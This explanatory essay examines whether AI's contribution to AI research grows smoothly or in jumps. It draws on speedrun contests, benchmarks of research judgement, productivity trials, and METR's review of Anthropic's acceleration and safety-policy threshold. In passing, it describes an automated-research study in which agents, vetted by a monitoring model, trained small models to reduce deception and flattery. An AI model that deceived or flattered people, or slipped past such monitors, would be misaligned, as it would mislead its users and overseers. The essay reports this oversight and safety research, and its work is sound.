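| Invented during the contest | 1.6 times | 14% |

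The contest was itself a small example of catch-up, since most of the first twenty records came from adopting techniques that were already common in frontier research. Only one of those twenty contained a new invention, compared with a third of the later records.

The official history credits four records to AI agents, each with a human partner. One team's agent reorganised how the chips shared work, and two others sped up low-level calculations. The fourth, called Station, adjusted the training schedule and found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a fault that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate, and none as an invention.

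METR warns against reading this as a judgment on agents' originality, because the four records look much like recent human ones. Nobody has published how much computing power the agents used, how closely people directed them, or how many attempts failed. In a later note on such contests, METR says that reports are biased towards successes.

Shallow and moderate ideas also account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speed-up, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. The kinds of ideas that agents contribute have therefore produced most of the gains in this contest, but deep ideas may matter more outside it. The third record introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training, and the makers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Many tricks for a model with 124 million parameters probably don't help one a thousand times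 larger.

Agents have since worked on the contest with far less direction. The AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents for two weeks on a version that allows changes only to the optimiser, the training schedule, the starting values and some other settings. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours, and cut the number of steps needed to reach the target accuracy to 2,930, only 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

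Prime Intellect later repeated the exercise with newer models and no internet access, when the human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the others. They differed from weaker models in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method. So some of what people call research judgement improves with general ability, at least when the question is narrow and results come quickly.

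### Searching instead of judging

When each trial takes few resources, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested agents on reducing ten faults, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in small open models. The researchers picked these faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed.

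For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

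$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement. The program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

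The agents made steady progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

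The people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best score from roughly 150 attempts, which is partly luck because the scores are noisy. The study therefore doesn't treat this as a direct contest. In a more informative comparison, 30 runs started from a human idea, while in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. An expert's good initial judgement made no measurable difference, presumably because the agents soon learned from the score what worked.

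The agents' ideas also seemed about as novel as the human ones. A language model rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods for two faults at 39 and 42, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the agents' ideas had to pass a novelty filter, the ratings rose to 64 and 66. A model may be a poor judge of novelty, but these results don't suggest that the agents could only repeat what they had read.

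Finding ideas by trial and error takes more compute as experiments grow. If a share $p$ of ideas works and each trial takes $c$ GPU-hours, a success takes $c/p$ GPU-hours on average. With half an hour on one GPU per trial, and one idea in a hundred working, that is 50 GPU-hours. Better judgement about which ideas to try, raising the share to one in ten, would save 45 of them, which hardly matters. If each trial instead needs 1,000 GPUs for a week, or 168,000 GPU-hours, the same improvement would save about 15 million GPU-hours per success. A laboratory can therefore automate its small experiments without good judgement, but it needs good judgement for its biggest decisions.

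### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement directly in *TASTE*, also at Anthropic. A model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt confident.

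The experts' estimated agreement was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 68% among those who reported strong confidence, and to 77% on the final 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though both were among the best models at long practical tasks.

With only 92 pairs, someone flipping a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, though clearly below the human estimate. Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models scored roughly within that range, so the scores don't reliably show which model judges best. But if good judgement came automatically with general ability, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol should have done clearly better than guessing.

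Part of the shortfall may come from how the test presents the choice. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same research question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs that came from different questions. The ARC-AGI-3 episode showed that an unsuitable setup can hide a lot of a model's ability, and far fewer people have tried to improve scores on TASTE than on ARC-AGI-3.

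Other attempts to measure judgement also lack a reliable answer key. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the paper cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of a project's worth. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real proposals to test whether models can recognise an unsound idea before anyone spends money on it. They call this a fundamental bottleneck for automated research and say existing benchmarks rarely test it.

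Office work also requires judgement, even when it doesn't involve choosing a research programme. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own research work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly found that one of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted.

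### Whether an imported method could close the gap

Programming is a large part of AI researchers' work and among the best-served uses of AI, so the engineering side of AI research is clearly not neglected as Go was in 2015. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI ability was mainly in programming and mathematics, which the laboratories had deliberately worked on and where computers can check the answers. Progress in mathematics shows how far models can improve under those conditions.

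Research judgement lags behind engineering, but it is a lagging domain in the strict sense only if existing methods could do much better with more effort. Low scores don't establish that. Models may choose badly between proposals because nobody has trained them to choose well, in which case existing methods could still produce a gain. Or the methods that worked for programming may not work without a checkable answer. Fable 5's better score on pairs from different questions slightly favours the first explanation, as does the success of the newest models in Prime Intellect's narrow contest. The near-chance scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on TASTE fit either explanation.

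AlphaGo's training suggests a way to obtain checkable answers. Nobody can look up whether a position halfway through a game of Go is good, so AlphaGo's designers trained a network on positions from finished games, where the winner was known. A laboratory could similarly train a model to predict the results of experiments it has already run. OpenAI has tracked the number of its researchers' experiments since January 2025, and every agent that runs thousands of trials adds more examples. Training a model this way would be an imported method, like the image classifiers that DeepMind borrowed for AlphaGo Zero.

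The main difficulty is getting enough examples. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games. At the rate Prime Intellect's agents worked, 29 million training runs would take over a century, even though those runs trained only a tiny model. A language model that has already read the research literature would need far fewer examples than a network that starts from nothing, but no one knows how many. The records also contain only the ideas that someone thought worth trying. An experiment shows whether a method lowered an error rate that week, but the value of a research direction may depend on what other people build on it over several years.

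If the method did work, the jump could look enormous when measured in years of progress at judgement's earlier rate. Suppose judgement has improved at a tenth of the rate of general methods for two years, and then catches up at once. By the earlier formula, $J = 2 \times (10 - 1)$, or 18 years, which is more than the jump in Go. The number is large mostly because judgement had been improving so slowly. The jump would deliver only 1.8 years' worth of general progress.

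Frequent testing would give less warning of a jump in research judgement than of one in engineering, because there are few tests of judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so even the established tests are becoming less useful. A laboratory might first notice that its researchers had stopped overruling their AI agents.

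Research managers have good reason to overrule AI models now. A model that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time saves a manager almost no work, because she still has to read both. At 77%, it would be about as reliable as a colleague, and she might start to let it decide smaller questions alone.

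## How steady gains in ability can become sudden gains in usefulness

AI could improve by a few points a year and still become useful suddenly, once a manager can trust its choices. Yudkowsky made this argument using nuclear reactors and aeroplanes as examples, but simple arithmetic is enough to test it. The sudden gain could come from AI's reliability over many steps, the share of work it takes over, or the effort needed to check its work.

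### Reliability over many steps

Most research tasks have many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. A 20-step task then succeeds about 12% of the time at 90% per step, and about 82% of the time at 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$:

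$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An AI that must get every step of a task right has an even chance of completing about 7 steps if its success rate per step is 90%, 69 steps if it is 99%, and 693 if it is 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible tasks ten times as long.

This change is less abrupt when measured in calendar time. For the success rate on the 20-step task to rise from 12% to 82%, the length of task that the model can handle has to grow about 10.5-fold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, so the rise would take about fourteen months. The success rate on a 2,000-step task would rise later, but just as gradually.

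Measured success rates change more slowly still. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR ranked tasks by how long a person needs for them. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. If models had a constant chance of success at each step, the gap would be only about three times, as the philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, they would need eight to ten months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length, instead of the six and a half months that a constant chance of success predicts.

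Ord later concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same gentle slope. A gradual average can therefore hide sharper changes in individual tasks. Zhao also cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs. When a model attempted the same task several times, every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. On most tasks, then, a given model either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

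The formula also leaves out how mistakes affect later steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Seeing their own earlier errors made them more likely to err again, though this did not happen with models that reason before answering. When asked to do all the steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. This jump in reliability came from a new method, not from steady improvement.

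### The share of work that AI does

Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of a researcher's work without taking any of her time, and she spends the hours she saves on the rest. Her output rises by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. Going from 50% to 55% raises output by 11%, but going from 90% to 95% doubles it, because it halves her remaining work. The last column below assumes instead that she spends a tenth of the original time instructing the AI and checking its work.

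| Share of work that AI does | Output if AI needs no human time | Output if AI's share still takes a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

A little supervision removes most of the explosive growth at the end and limits the gain to a factor of ten, no matter how much of the work AI does.

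The fraction is the share of working time, not the share of code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Putting that 80% into the formula, for a fivefold gain, would be a mistake because researchers do much besides coding. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of AI-written code into a speed-up for engineers. A forecasting model from METR (2026) estimates that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI R&D in January 2026, for a gain of 1.33 to 2 times.

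### The cost of checking

AI can do a task quite well and still be no help. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, compare the time a person needs to do a step, $t_M$, with the time needed to instruct the AI and check one attempt, $t_A$. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the person keeps trying until one does, using AI saves time only when

$$\frac{t_A}{q} < t_M$$

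If a job takes an hour by hand and each AI attempt takes half an hour of someone's attention, using AI saves time only if more than half the attempts succeed. At a 40% success rate, the job would take 75 minutes on average, so it would make more sense to do it by hand.

One check can also cover several steps. The 20-step task might take a person 200 minutes, while instructing the AI and checking its result takes 20 minutes. In this example, the person can't tell whether the AI went wrong until the end.

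| Success rate per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Average human time with AI | Gain over working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 516 minutes | none |
| 89% | 10% | 206 minutes | none |
| 90% | 12% | 164 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 95% | 36% | 56 minutes | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 82% | 24 minutes | 8.2 times |

Between 89% and 90% reliability, the best policy changes from giving the AI nothing to giving it everything. Use of AI therefore jumps, but output does not, because at the break-even point both ways of working take equally long. The gain then grows fast from zero, so a company that switched at exactly the right moment would see its output accelerate. If it noticed only when reliability had reached 95%, it would get a 3.6-fold gain all at once. Such a threshold therefore makes frequent retesting more valuable, and a company that neglects to retest is more likely to see a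 jump.

Handing over several steps together can also make it worthwhile to include steps that AI does badly. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is judged separately, only the last is worth giving to AI, and the three take 35.4 units of human time. Giving AI all three and checking only the final result takes 15.6 units, even though only about 26% of attempts succeed. The calculation assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the previous one. METR's repeated runs suggest that this is often untrue, in which case retrying is less useful and AI has to be more reliable before handing over the steps saves time.

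### Developers on both sides of break-even

People do not always know which side of the break-even point they are on. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

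The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings showed that developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If 44% were the chance of success in the formula above, using the AI would save time only if instructing and checking it took less than 44% of the time needed to do the work manually. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they lost time only because they misjudged how much it was helping. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents could often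 write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests. Someone still has to read all of such work, even though it is nearly finished.

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the newcomers the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but taken at face value, the estimates imply that AI went from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up within about a year.

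METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the data. Many developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long a single task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

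Developers' refusals to work without AI are better evidence of a threshold than the time estimates. In early 2025, METR could still pay experienced developers to work without AI, but a year later many refused. Lower pay explains part of the change, though METR attributes most of it to higher expectations of AI. As in the 20-step example, developers' use of AI can change abruptly even if their output does not.

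### Value and speed

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but what they measure depends on how they define a gain. A note on productivity from METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and makes four program changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI then doubles her speed at program changes, so she makes eight and still writes four documents. Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The value of her work rises by somewhere between the two, and if value is the square root of the product of documents and program changes, it rises by 41%.

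The gap widens when AI makes one kind of work much faster. If a program change used to take five hours and now takes one, the three figures become 67% for the old workload, 124% for value and 200% for the new workload. METR uses "Cadillac tasks" to mean work that people do only because AI has made it quick. When a model can first do a kind of job, the measured speed-up can be very large even though the job was hardly worth doing. METR (2026) estimated from its staff's sessions with Claude Code that the tasks seven people gave it in January 2026 would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it, depending on the person. METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the seven became.

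In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. On one version, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5 times for March 2027. These medians rise steadily, but they could hide sudden jumps for individuals if different people crossed a threshold at different times.

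METR gives several reasons to think the survey answers are too high. Developers in its first trial had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

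### Eight times as much code

Company records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the old level. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In July 2026, Kwa argued that the increase still implies an uplift equivalent to researchers working more than twice as fast. Like Cotra's, this measure of uplift is based on faster researchers rather than extra staff.

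Kwa treats research output as a combination of code, $q_c$, and everything else that researchers produce, $q_o$:

$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which he sets at one half. He assumes AI doesn't help with anything else, so $q_o$ stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83.

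This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Changing that assumption makes little difference because researchers choose how to spend their time.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
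| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers should spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, leaving them many extra hours for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they should spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code, and each extra line is worth more. If code can't replace other work at all (an elasticity of zero), code output could at most double, because any more would be useless.

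The result is more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. If that share is one third instead of one half, the uplift is exactly 2, and if it is a quarter, the uplift is 1.7. Kwa considers one half a reasonable middle value but is quite unsure of it. He also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66.

He also assumes that the new code is as concise and useful as the old, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a factor of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the version with unimportant code then gives an uplift of only 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for instance, have built tools that nobody would have bothered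 to write by hand.

Nate Rush, who helped run METR's first trial, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6 by Kwa's formula. But AI surely helps with some work besides code, and if it made that work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's 2.83 would rise to 3.22. He settles on about 2.5. I find a figure near two easier to defend, because Rush's corrections are modest and METR has seen both problems in practice.

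The quarterly figures come closer than anything else here to showing a threshold. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If it grew at a constant percentage rate through 2025, the rise in the first quarter of 2026 equalled almost four quarters of growth at that rate, which put output about eight months ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic links the steeper climb to models that could work on their own for longer. Under Kwa's formula, the three figures correspond to uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. So even if every line was worth writing, usefulness rose by only half in the fastest quarter, while the amount of code more than doubled.

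### What would make many tasks cross together

A threshold for each task need not produce a threshold for research as a whole, because tasks differ in difficulty and cross at different times. OpenAI's agents, for example, do far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models. METR's forecasting model assumes that the share of work AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute, $E$, grows. If $E_h$ is the level at which AI can do half the work, the formula for output per researcher becomes

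$$\frac{1}{1-f} = 1 + \left(\frac{E}{E_h}\right)^{v}$$

where $v$ reflects how quickly automation spreads. METR's range for $v$ runs from about 0.24 to 0.67.

| Effective compute, compared with the half-automation level | Output if automation spreads slowly | Output if it spreads quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 5.6 times |
| 100 times | 4.0 times | 23 times |
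| 1,000 times | 6.2 times | 101 times |

Under METR's assumptions for early 2026, effective compute grows tenfold in about eleven months, so even the faster column shows rapid growth rather than a jump.

But the smooth curve depends on the hardest tasks being spread out. METR based its model on the AI Futures Model, in which AI can take over all coding, but deliberately assumes that AI never automates everything. Suppose instead that AI takes over an equal amount of work each month and finishes after 40 months. Output per researcher doubles in the first 20 months and reaches ten times its original level after 36. It then doubles in the next two months and again in the month after that. The outcome depends on the last tenth of the work, for which there is the least evidence.

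Frequent model releases also smooth progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that quickly picks all the apples within its reach and then has to stop. Each generation of models would then bring a one-time gain, followed by a slowdown until a more capable model arrives. They still expect overall progress to look smooth, because new models and better software around them arrive so often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve. In this analogy, extra copies of an agent may not help much, because they can reach only the same apples. In March 2026 a single agent could improve a heavily studied algorithm by about as much as a week of professional work, but a second run would not add another week's worth.

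Many tasks could reach the break-even point together if the same obstacle holds them all back. Checking is one such obstacle, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. In a retrospective test, its automated reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which is far too few for people to stop reading the code. But if automated review became trustworthy enough to cut the human time for the 20-step job from 20 minutes to two, the break-even point would fall from 89% per step to 79%. Every similar job with a per-step success rate between those figures would become worth handing over at the same time, even if the model doing the work had not improved.

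A weak step in the middle of a job can have the same effect. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. If the easy and hard steps alternate, using AI saves no time, but if the two easy steps are next to each other, it is worth giving AI both. By the same logic, if AI got better at a hard step between two easy ones, a company might hand over all three.

Anthropic's records contain a possible example of many tasks coming within a model's ability at about the same time. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. If the difficulty of tasks were spread as Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubled every four months, a rise that large should take more than a year. This is weak evidence, because another Claude model judged the results and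 the mix of tasks may have changed. Still, the work that people keep for themselves in AI research mostly consists of similar decisions about what to try and which results to trust. A method that made models good at one of these decisions could well make them good at many others.

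## What the laboratories' records for 2025 and 2026 show

If many research tasks had become worth handing to AI at about the same time, AI systems should have begun improving faster soon afterwards, unless bottlenecks offset the gain. Three companies have released figures that could show such a speed-up, and the results differ. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as they did before. The improvement of OpenAI's models has sped up enormously on one measure and hardly at all on another. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up.

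### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with combined hours equal to those of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the analysis but did not pay them. The METR staff saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

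METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In effect, METR fitted a line with a bend in it. After the bend, at time $t_0$, the score is

$$S(t) = a + rt + (k-1)\,r\,(t-t_0)$$

Here $a$ sets the height of the line, $r$ is the old yearly gain (about 15 points), and $k$ is the factor by which that gain has grown. With $k = 1.9$, the new gain is about 29 points a year.

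The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test problems is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 times the old rate, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because rival companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor standard of comparison.

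Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown during the year. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size of that share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

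Larger training runs are an unlikely explanation, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and many used far fewer. Tadepalli's explanation, that computing power for experiments grew faster, is still possible.

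METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the year ahead. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The pace therefore doubled without a complete automated researcher.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. The public can examine the index, but on its own it supports anything from almost no change to nearly a tripling. The narrower judgement of "about twice" rests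 partly on trust in METR.

### A threshold on a smooth quantity

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic's public statements about AI accelerating research changed between February and August. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it fully. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too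 high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met that threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

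The public message went from "not yet" to "met" in three months, although the private estimate had been close to two all along. The quantity itself did not jump. The message changed suddenly because it depended on a threshold, just as handing over a job depends on a break-even point.

### One step at Claude Mythos Preview

A rival reading of Anthropic's record is that its models made a single jump in April 2026 and then went back to improving at the old rate. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier leading models. Anthropic put the slope of that line at 13.6 points a year, so the formula used for Go gives a jump of 5.8/13.6 years, or about five months. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only one point above the same line.

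On this reading, AI caused very little of the change. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The AI models available to them at the time were from an earlier, weaker generation.

In April, nobody could have distinguished this jump from an acceleration. The table compares the two, assuming that the old rate was 15 points a year and that the acceleration began in October 2025.

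| Date | Points above the old line after a single step in April | Points above the old line at 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0 | 3.4 |
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

The April scores differ by one point. Epoch AI's own index gives an idea of how precisely such scores can be measured, with an interval for Gemini 3 Pro that runs from 151.5 to 158.4. By October the two readings are almost eight points apart, so telling which is right depends on the most recent models, many of which are unreleased.

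In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos and no other change. He thinks this argument fails once internal models are included. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

More scores appeared on 4 December, when Anthropic's chief science officer published a longer record. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was answering a similar release by OpenAI. 机器之心 lists the scores:

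| Month in 2026 | Released model | Its AECI score | Score of the unreleased model from that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 169.9 | |
| August | Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 |
| November | | | 186.3 |

If Anthropic had returned to 15 points a year after Mythos, its best model by November would have been expected to score at most about 176, six points above Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model released by then, scored 179.4, three points above that expectation, and the unreleased November model exceeded it by ten. From Fable 5 to the unreleased model, scores rose at about 2.6 times the old rate. That estimate is probably too high, because METR dated unreleased models from the day most employees could use them, and if Kaplan did the same, his internal models are dated earlier in their development than the released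 ones. The index may also be less reliable near the top, since METR notes that models have nearly exhausted many of its benchmarks. Even so, the scores no longer fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate.

A jump combined with an acceleration fits the data well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and allowed the slope to change. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of it. If there was both a jump and an acceleration, Anthropic's record contains a jump of about five months, made mainly by people, and an acceleration smaller than METR's, to which AI contributed increasingly.

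dprkay also fitted the Opus models separately and found that they had been improving at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos family. Two such lines must soon meet, so the smaller models appear to be catching up. Anthropic may be distilling them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This would be a catch-up within one company, on a scale of weeks or months.

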